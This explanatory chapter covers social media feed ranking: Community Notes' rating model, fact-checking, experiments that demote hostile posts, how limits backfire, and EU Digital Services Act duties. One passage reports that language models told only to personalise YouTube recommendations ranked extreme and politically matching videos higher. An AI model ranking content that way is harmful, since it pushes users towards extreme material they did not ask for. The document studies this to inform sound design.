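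A designer can make the classifier's flags more reliable by reducing false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true posts, about 65% of its flags would be correct. Checking posts that are more likely to be false, such as those users complain about, also helps. If 20% of those posts are false, about 82% of the original classifier's flags would be correct. A second check on each flagged post would also help, but less if both checks make the same mistakes, as two language models trained on similar text may well do.

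### How Community Notes works

X began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections, called notes, and other volunteers rate them. Suppose Ben is a volunteer and sees post B. He marks it as potentially misleading and writes a note with a link to the council's minutes. Other volunteers rate his note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0, according to *Community Notes by X*. Each person rates only a few notes, so the table of people and notes is mostly empty, like the table of people and videos in collaborative filtering.

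The software fills the gaps with a factor model. *Understanding Birdwatch* gives the formula for the predicted rating of note n by user u:

r = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

The term μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(u) is how lenient this rater is. f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from which people tend to agree about which notes, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. The product f(u) · f(n) accounts for support that a note gets because it suits the rater's viewpoint. i(n) measures how helpful people find the note after the software has allowed for viewpoint, and the note appears only if i(n) is high enough.

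In the invented example below, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps at −1 and +1 on the scale. The threshold is 0.4, a value X has used.

| | Rating from camp −1 | Rating from camp +1 | Raters from camp −1 | Plain average | f(n) | i(n) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Note 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.92 | −0.40 | 0.30 | No |

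A simple vote would favour note 2, because most of its raters come from the camp that likes it. The factor model attributes that support to viewpoint and ranks note 1 higher. The real calculation also pulls estimates based on few ratings towards zero. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

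Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, but people still rate the notes. X sends these systems posts that users have asked about, so the posts are more likely to be misleading than randomly chosen ones.

Contributors can also write a note to say that a post is accurate, but X has not let such notes reach "helpful" status since 2022, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence of whether a post is true, and a designer basing P(false) on notes would need another source of evidence for posts without one.

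A note is a label for readers and does not directly lower the post's ranking score, or at least it did not in the programme's earlier years. It can still affect the ranking indirectly if people who read it stop liking and sharing the post.

### Speed, coverage and effect on sharing

Notes usually arrive after most of the sharing has happened. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and an average half-life for reposts of 6.25 hours. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts happen before the note appears. For notes on health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that writing and rating each took a median of roughly six to seven hours.

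X never displays most Community Notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed the 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 8.9% of those by people and 18.0% of those by AI. Most of the others got too few ratings for a verdict, and some got plenty, but from only one side. Of the notes people wrote on political subjects, X displayed 5.7%. This is a predictable result of requiring agreement, since *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites evidence that contributors tend to rate their opponents' notes as unhelpful.

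These percentages don't measure the share of false posts that get a note, because nobody proposes a note for most posts, and some proposed notes are unnecessary or wrong. A sample of false posts gives a better estimate. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* examined widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

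Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. SpaceXAI's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026 and proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. But writing notes faster does not fix the shortage of raters that delays verdicts. R Street Institute found that AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict, about as long as the 6.3 hours for human notes.

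Reusing notes would save some of the raters' time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky. For 48% of the matching posts they found, the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared. However, in a separate test, about 27% of their software's matches were wrong, so attaching notes automatically would put many of them under the wrong posts.

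When a note does appear, people share the post less. Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in the spring of 2023, including 6,757 on which a note was displayed. For each noted post, they combined posts without a displayed note into a weighted average, called a synthetic control, that closely matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts before its note appeared. The estimated effect is the difference between the noted post and its synthetic control after the note appeared.

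| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes appear late. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 suggests that only about a quarter of reposts would have happened after the note. The comparison is imperfect because posts whose notes won agreement may have been more obviously false than the rest. But when the researchers analyzed the data as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, which makes it less likely that sharing was already falling for other reasons.

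*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the programme had reduced engagement with misleading posts overall. This is compatible with a real effect on individual posts, because a cut of about a tenth in the minority that get a note is hard to detect across the platform. Corrected users also don't seem to post fewer misleading posts afterwards (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

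### Ranking for accuracy without judging each post

A designer might avoid P(false) by favouring posts that tend to make people's beliefs more accurate. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested this idea experimentally in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. They also presented the experiment at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

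In the first stage, 497 Americans voted for or against 72 short posts on six topics, or passed. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. In the second stage, 995 other Americans gave their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic, and gave their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

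- Random selection.
- The most votes of any kind, for or against.
- The most votes in favour from the participant's own political side, which the researchers call personalised engagement.
- The most even balance of support from liberals and conservatives, a form of bridging.
- Posts that the other side liked and the participant's own side tended to pass over. The researchers call this intelligence-based ranking, because it aims to show people useful arguments that their own side neglects.

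The researchers measured error as the squared distance between a belief and the outcome, which counts as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a group's average forecast that July will set a record rises from 60 to 70, and July does set one, the group's error drops from 1,600 to 900. They drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition and compared how much the groups improved. The table shows how often a group with the intelligence-based ranking did better than a group with another ranking, averaged over the three forecasts. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

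| Intelligence-based ranking compared with | Better group forecast | Better individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Most votes of any kind | 17% | 25% |

The ranking designed for accuracy beat three of the alternatives but lost clearly to a plain count of votes. Participants found the plain count's posts less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed, so an unpleasant feed can still inform people. Personalised engagement did worst on accuracy, although participants rated its posts the most insightful. Unlike the plain count, it used only one side's votes and ignored votes against, and we cannot tell from the experiment which difference mattered more.

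In 65% of comparisons on the three matters of opinion, bridging brought people's views closer together than personalised engagement did. It did worse than each of the other three rankings, including random selection.

Each ranking had only about 200 participants, and the 10,000 groups were all drawn from those same people. With 12 posts per topic and three forecasts, one persuasive post could decide a result, and the effects varied greatly by topic. Participants also could not scroll away from the posts they were given. In *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Lorenz-Spreen calls the rankings "highly simplified" and warns that a better feed has little value if users leave the platform. The experiment shows that the choice of ranking can affect accuracy, but not that any of these formulas would improve it on Facebook.

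### Meta's fact-checkers

Facebook began working with outside fact-checking organisations in December 2016. When they rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and showed it lower in people's feeds. It also reduced the reach of accounts that repeatedly posted false content. In the terms used above, Facebook applied a large penalty to posts rated false and no penalty to unchecked posts, unless they came from those accounts.

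On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that fact-checkers' biases affected what they chose to check and how, and that the programme had too often restricted legitimate political speech. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they had created. Fact-checking organisations replied that Meta, not they, had decided what happened to the posts they rated. Many critics saw the change as a concession to Donald Trump, who had long accused Facebook of bias and was about to return to the presidency.

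Meta also announced that it would use automated filters mainly for serious violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful material as a result, but said it would remove fewer innocent people's posts. The base-rate example involves the same trade-off, where a less sensitive classifier misses more false posts but flags fewer true ones.

Meta replaced the fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes. It began the American roll-out on 18 March 2025, when more than 200,000 people had signed up to contribute, according to The Log Out Report. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm, but said that a note would not reduce a post's reach. It therefore moved the judgement from professionals to volunteers and also set λ to zero for the posts they corrected. Meta could have made the first change without the second by ranking posts with notes lower, as it had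 done with posts that failed a fact-check.

Its effect on the amount of falsehood in American feeds is unclear. The results from X suggest that notes alone would reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to, but that many would be attached late. Without the fact-checkers' verdicts in the United States, outsiders will also find it harder to measure any increase in falsehood.

### Should a company decide what is true?

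Many people object to any accuracy term because it lets a company judge public arguments. The makers of Community Notes took this objection seriously, and recall in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that many people did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Companies also make mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, but it stopped that May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Even a carefully tested classifier could be unfair. If it wrongly flagged 5% of one party's true posts and 10% of another's, a single λ would penalise the second party's true posts at twice the rate of the first's.

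One reply is that the company already chooses what people see, and that leaving accuracy out of the formula is the same as setting λ, the weight on accuracy, to zero. This is a good answer to the claim that ranking by engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that the company would use a larger λ fairly. To score accuracy, the company would have to take positions on subjects like vaccines and elections, which it doesn't need to do to predict replies.

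Defenders of demotion also point out that the post stays online, where anyone can look for it. This argument is reasonable when the penalty is small and the platform discloses it. It is much less convincing when the penalty is so large that hardly anyone sees the post, or when authors cannot find out that a low accuracy estimate caused the demotion.

A designer can also let outsiders decide what is accurate. Meta tried this, and the accusations of bias moved to the fact-checkers. Community Notes handles the problem better, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree, and X publishes the ratings and the code so that others can check the result. But X still writes the rules, and agreement is evidence of truth but not proof, since both camps can share a mistake. The method is also least likely to produce a note on the political questions that divide people most. Community Notes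 can therefore answer the charge of bias, but only by leaving many false posts uncorrected.

Some claims can be checked without taking sides in a political dispute. For example, anyone can read the council's minutes to see whether they contain a plan to ban bicycles. A platform could apply its penalty only to claims of this kind, publish its error rates for different political groups, and let authors appeal. It would then miss posts that mislead people without stating anything false. Such posts are common. R Street Institute found that human contributors on X selected "missing important context" for 59.5% of the notes in which they called a post misleading, and "factual error" for 58.1%.

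## How can a designer add limits on social harm?

The council's minutes show that post B is false, but no document shows whether reading it will make Ana despise neighbours who vote for the other party. To limit this kind of harm, a designer first has to define it precisely enough for software to recognise it. The software's estimate of that harm can then enter the ranking as a filter, a penalty or a cap, as P(false) does.

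### Turning a harm into a number

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for hostility between American political parties. The paper uses "societal objective function" to mean a term in a ranking that is based on a concept social scientists have already defined and measured. Social scientists write precise definitions so that different people will rate the same text in the same way, and such definitions can also serve as instructions for a language model.

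The researchers began by choosing the concept, or construct: anti-democratic attitudes. An earlier political science study had measured it with eight variables:

- dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity)
- approval of undemocratic practices
- approval of violence in the party's cause
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
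- unwillingness to mix with the other side (social distance)
- judging political facts by which party they suit

They then turned the variables into a codebook, a set of written rules for rating posts, and people used it to rate a prepared set of political posts. The raters' agreement was 0.895 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Designers have to check agreement before building any software, because a model cannot reproduce a judgement that people don't agree on.

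Next they tested whether using the ratings to change the feed would reduce partisan animosity. They divided 1,380 Democrats and Republicans among several versions of the feed. Compared with a feed ordered by engagement, moving the worst-rated posts down reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. A reduction of 0.25 would take someone from the 50th percentile of animosity to about the 40th. Participants engaged as much as before and rated the experience no worse.

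Jia and colleagues then automated the ratings. They gave GPT-4 a description of each variable, without any rated examples, and added up its eight scores for each post. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the posts in the same order. In a further experiment with 558 people, moving posts down according to GPT-4's scores again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations.

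Some constructs are much harder to define. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants label whether 300 YouTube videos were conspiratorial or extreme. Their agreement was only 0.44 on a similar scale, and a third person settled the disputes. A language model then found 88% of the videos with a final label of conspiratorial or extreme, but only 62% of the videos it flagged had that label. Some of those errors probably come from the definition, since the assistants also applied it differently from each other.

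Designers can also train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing instructions for a language model. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used people's ratings of online comments to train classifiers for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, fearmongering and insult. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used these classifiers in a large field experiment but dropped the one for nuance, because it mostly responded to comment length and would have favoured people who write long comments.

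The last step is to set the weights. One of the rankings in that experiment scored each post as

score = C − ½M − ½T

where C is the average of six constructive qualities, T is the average of four kinds of abuse, and M covers manipulative rhetoric. M averages fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined value for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The team combined those three because their classifiers gave strongly correlated results. If each had counted separately, they would have made up three-fifths of M instead of a third, and an outraged post would have lost more simply because the team had three overlapping measures of outrage.

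This formula has no term for engagement, but engagement still influenced the feed because the software could only reorder the first 50 or so posts that the platform had already selected. The designers chose the two halves in the formula rather than deriving them from data, and only an experiment could show whether the resulting feed did less harm.

### Asking users

Platforms can also ask people directly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 specialists, many of them from seven large platforms, compared what their companies had learned. The paper supports many of its points with leaked Facebook documents, but for others the only evidence is what the participants said.

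Five of the seven platforms were already predicting how users would answer survey questions about individual posts, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. Even with a correlation this weak, the selection arithmetic used earlier implies that the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would average about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in actual answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a survey question about whether a post was worth people's time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the question did not mention truth.

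Surveys have the advantage of sampling people at random, whereas most engagement comes from a small share of very active users. But the answers depend on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. They also rarely give less than four out of five, so YouTube has used a scale with "not good" at the bottom and four positive ratings above it.

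Explicit controls, such as a button to see fewer posts of some kind, reach far fewer people. On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch any control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

The few people who use controls still provide useful information. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on signs of dislike, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and added its predictions to the ranking. The prevalence of what the company called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%, and users rated posts as slightly more worth their time.

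A platform can also consider who reacts to a post. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Ranking a feed by mixed engagement applies bridging, the principle behind Community Notes. It works only after people from both sides have seen a post, so new posts need some kind of prediction.

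### Moving hostile posts down on X

The participants in Jia's experiments read posts that researchers had prepared. Several of the same researchers then tried the method on people's own feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published a later version in 2025. The researchers worked without X's participation by having 1,256 Democrats and Republicans install a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds before they saw them.

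A language model counted how many of the eight anti-democratic attitudes each political post expressed, and a post with four or more counted as hostile. Suppose a post calls the other party's voters thugs, tells people not to do business with them, and urges them to vote out any councillor who cooperates with them. It expresses three of the attitudes (partisan animosity, social distance and opposition to cooperation), so it stays where it is. If the post also claimed that those voters planned to take everyone's bicycles, and dismissed meeting minutes that showed otherwise, that could add a fourth attitude and make the post count as hostile.

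For the first three days, the extension left feeds unchanged, and about 11% of the posts that participants saw were hostile. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Change compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
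|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first change in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The second interval is similarly wide. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but they ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the shifts lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared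 by then.

Guess and colleagues had found no change in polarization after three months of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Their result may differ from that of Piccardi and colleagues because switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once, removing some hostile posts and bringing in others. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts they expected to cause hostility and left most of the rest alone.

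They found no statistically significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large drop. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. If those differences were real, reshares fell by more than a third and likes by about a sixth, which X would certainly notice. More encouragingly for a platform, hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, so replacing one with the other might reduce engagement only slightly.

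### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes work for longer and on more than one platform. They held a competition for new rankings, from which expert judges chose three, and they added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit. The final sample was 9,386 American adults, including a control group that kept its ordinary feeds.

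The first ranking put posts with constructive qualities higher. The second also put abusive and manipulative posts lower, using the formula with C, M and T. The third replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value. The fifth filled up to 15% of the feed with news from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings.

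In the table below, polarization and reported experiences are in standard deviations, and active time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experiences | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts higher | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive higher, toxic lower | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
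| Posts that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Posts both parties might value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The measure combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but this change was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change is significant on its own.

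Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5 degrees as similar to the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between two ratings, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured a change in warmth towards the other party alone.

People reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the change in polarization, because the estimate is 3.2 times its standard error, compared with about 2.3. The decline came mainly from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that posts from strangers may have displaced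 posts people valued. The second ranking looks best on this evidence, because it reduced polarization without a detectable loss in experience.

The experiment found no effect on wellbeing, empathy with the other party, or support for political violence. It also found no effect on news knowledge, even among people who received extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

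The pooled figures for time may be unreliable, because they are almost identical to those the paper reports for the first two rankings combined, and the paper does not explain why. A simple average of the five rankings gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a rise of 0.13 on X and a fall of 0.12 on Reddit, so the rise on X may be less than half the pooled figure. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit, so even small changes amount to several percent.

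The researchers conclude that these rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The figures for X support this, but those for Facebook don't. People may also have moved some of their time from Facebook to X, in which case X would not gain if every platform made the same change.

Bridging, which here meant ranking posts by predicted approval from both parties, did worse than the theory behind it suggests. The language model rated each post from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging each party's average supporter would find it, and a post needed at least a 3 for both parties. This ranking had the smallest effect on polarization and cut time on X by about a sixth. The team had not systematically checked the model's ratings against people's, so the problem could be bridging itself or only this way of predicting approval.

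The changes applied only in Chrome on desktop computers, and participants' phones kept showing the ordinary feeds. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find its sample, and only 3,739 participants completed the last survey. About 62% of participants leaned Democratic. Among those who had not used X before the changes began, the fall in polarization was about half as large and not significant.

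Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructively. That is possible, but creators could also learn to satisfy the classifiers without becoming less hostile.

### How a limit can backfire

A feed that learns from its users' behavior also learns from how they respond to attempts to restrain it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Among users randomly chosen to receive the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group. Their use at all hours rose by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks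 after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the system learned during the campaign. Suppose the system estimates that Ana would finish 20% of celebrity videos, and it recommends only kinds of video that it estimates she would finish at least 40% of the time. She would actually finish 60% of celebrity videos, but the system never shows her any, so it has no data to correct its estimate. The campaign then shows her ten and she finishes six, which raises the estimate above 40%. The estimate stays high after the campaign ends, so the system starts to recommend celebrity videos unrelated to sleep.

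The explanation fits the persistence of the effect, since the reminders alone could not keep people watching weeks after the platform stopped promoting them. It also suggests a fairly narrow lesson: a plain message saying that it was 2 a.m. would have revealed nothing about Ana's taste in videos, and a platform could have kept reactions to the reminders out of the training data.

A general-purpose language model asked only to personalise recommendations can also favour content that matches the user's politics. Ghasemian and colleagues gave three models summaries of what people had watched on YouTube and of the 30 videos YouTube then recommended, and told the models to rerank the recommendations to match each person's recent viewing. The analysis concentrated on people who had been watching right-leaning videos. In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the viewer's political lean had a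 50% chance of ranking above one that didn't, so the order favoured neither. The language models raised this chance to between 59% and 71%, although the instructions did not mention politics.

The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme material. The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video.

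| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Told only to match the person's viewing | 61% | 62% | 50% |
| Also told to broaden and demote | 43% | 29% | 24% |

With the extra instructions, the new lists lost most of the improvement in matching people's interests, but they still matched them at least as well as YouTube's order did. Nobody watched these reranked lists, so the results don't show how viewers would react. GPT-4o-mini also labeled the extreme content, with the 62% precision described earlier. Still, the comparison shows that a designer has to include a limit in the instructions. Two of the three models promoted extreme videos without one, and a designer could not have known in advance which model would not.

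People can also game a new signal, as content farms gamed viewing time. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of Twitter users reporting posts to advance their own causes. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of reports or by giving each user a trust score. Classifiers can also miss harmful posts. The software in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not move photos and videos that had no text, so a creator could have escaped demotion by putting an insult in a picture. A classifier trained on crude insults may also classify a politely contemptuous post as reasoned argument.

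### Testing a limit

A team that tests a limit should publish the outcomes it will judge the limit by before it sees any results. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes, so readers can see that most of them did not change. If they had chosen the outcomes afterwards, they could have reported the fall in polarization and left out the worse experiences.

The outcome also has to be one that the experiment can detect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% level requires about

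n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. A difference of 0.25, as in Jia's experiments, needs about 250. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 over one to six months, and a difference of 0.05 needs about 6,300. The 0.027 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would need about 21,500. Stray and colleagues managed with fewer because they measured how each person changed, which removes much of the variation between people.

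Platforms therefore have more success with specific goals. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It said it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but that increasing general wellbeing was very difficult.

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. To measure lasting effects, they need a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the change for months or years. In two cases, the first few weeks of results suggested that favouring quality reduces engagement, but later results suggested the opposite. Facebook removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts, from the rankings of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered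 the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the holdout's level after three months.

Short tests can also understate how much a change reduces the time people spend on a platform. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Their time on the platform fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In the three-month experiment in 2020, the drop was about a fifth.

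An average improvement can hide harm to some users. A 1% average improvement may be a 10% improvement for a tenth of users and no change for the rest, or a gain for most people and a loss for a few. Someone with an eating disorder may react to diet videos very differently from the average viewer, so a team should measure results separately for the groups most at risk. One change to YouTube's recommender aimed to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. The team should also check whether people take the same habits to another app, as some of the users with random feeds in India seem to have done.

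Neither the experiment in India nor an ordinary holdout can measure how creators respond. A platform could get some evidence by first making a change in a few randomly chosen countries or language communities. That would be slower, and the results would be less precise because there would be so few groups to compare.

### Whose values does the classifier contain?

Jia and colleagues point out that feeds already contain values, usually implicit ones such as time spent. Writing down a rubric lets people see what the feed favours and argue about it, but doesn't give them a reason to prefer one rubric to another.

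People can still disagree about how to apply the eight anti-democratic attitudes. To apply "support for undemocratic candidates", someone has to decide which candidates are undemocratic. Opposition to cooperation between parties can be stubbornness or a refusal to compromise on a serious wrong. Jigsaw's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to violate the writer's ethical values, so it would include a resident's furious and accurate post about a councillor who takes bribes. Penalizing outrage would therefore protect corrupt councillors as well as innocent ones.

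Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and on Republicans, and they describe the approach as bipartisan. But equal effects on readers do not show that the classifier treats authors equally. If it flagged one party's posts twice as often, readers on both sides could still end up feeling warmer towards their opponents. Jia and colleagues found that participants did not see the reranked feeds as a threat to free speech, but those participants were readers who had not written any of the posts that moved down.

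People may also disagree about whether the chosen construct is the harm that matters. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarization and support for violence or undemocratic practices. Their experiment reduced affective polarization without detectably changing support for violence. A platform that wanted less political violence could therefore meet its polarization target without reducing violence.

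Letting users define harm avoids some of these problems if the company asks honestly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a platform can test survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. They relay a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, users who answered were supporting a policy they had not been asked about.

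The company could instead let each person set the limits, but so few people change any setting that its default would still determine what nearly everyone sees. Bridging gives the decision to people who usually disagree, by favoring posts that both sides approve of. This protects each large camp from the other but does much less for small groups. A civil, accurate post about a minority's rights would fail if the average supporter of each party found it uninteresting.

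## What do regulators and courts require?

Companies and researchers chose the limits described so far. A company that adopts such a limit alone risks losing users to rivals, but a law can impose it on every company. Most existing rules require a company to explain its ranking, offer an alternative or reduce the resulting harm, without restricting what the ranking may maximise. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, came closer to regulating the objective itself in November 2026, when it suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos.

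### The EU's duties on recommender systems

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, contains three main duties on recommender systems.

Article 27 requires platforms, except the smallest, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they need not publish the weights. For example, a platform could explain that replies matter more than likes without revealing how much more.

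Article 38 covers only very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version can still maximise engagement. For example, it could rank videos by the share of all viewers who finish them, which requires no profile of Ana, and a gripping false video could still come first. A Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the version without profiling, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios hacia* (2026).

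Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These include risks to elections, public health, minors and mental wellbeing, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing how they rank content. IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains that the DSA does not ban addictive design directly. To challenge an objective, the Commission has to show that the objective creates a risk that the company failed to assess or reduce properly.

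### The findings against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission first applied these duties to the overall design of a feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and for offering screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss. The Commission suggested effective breaks, limits on endless scrolling and unspecified changes to the recommender system. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

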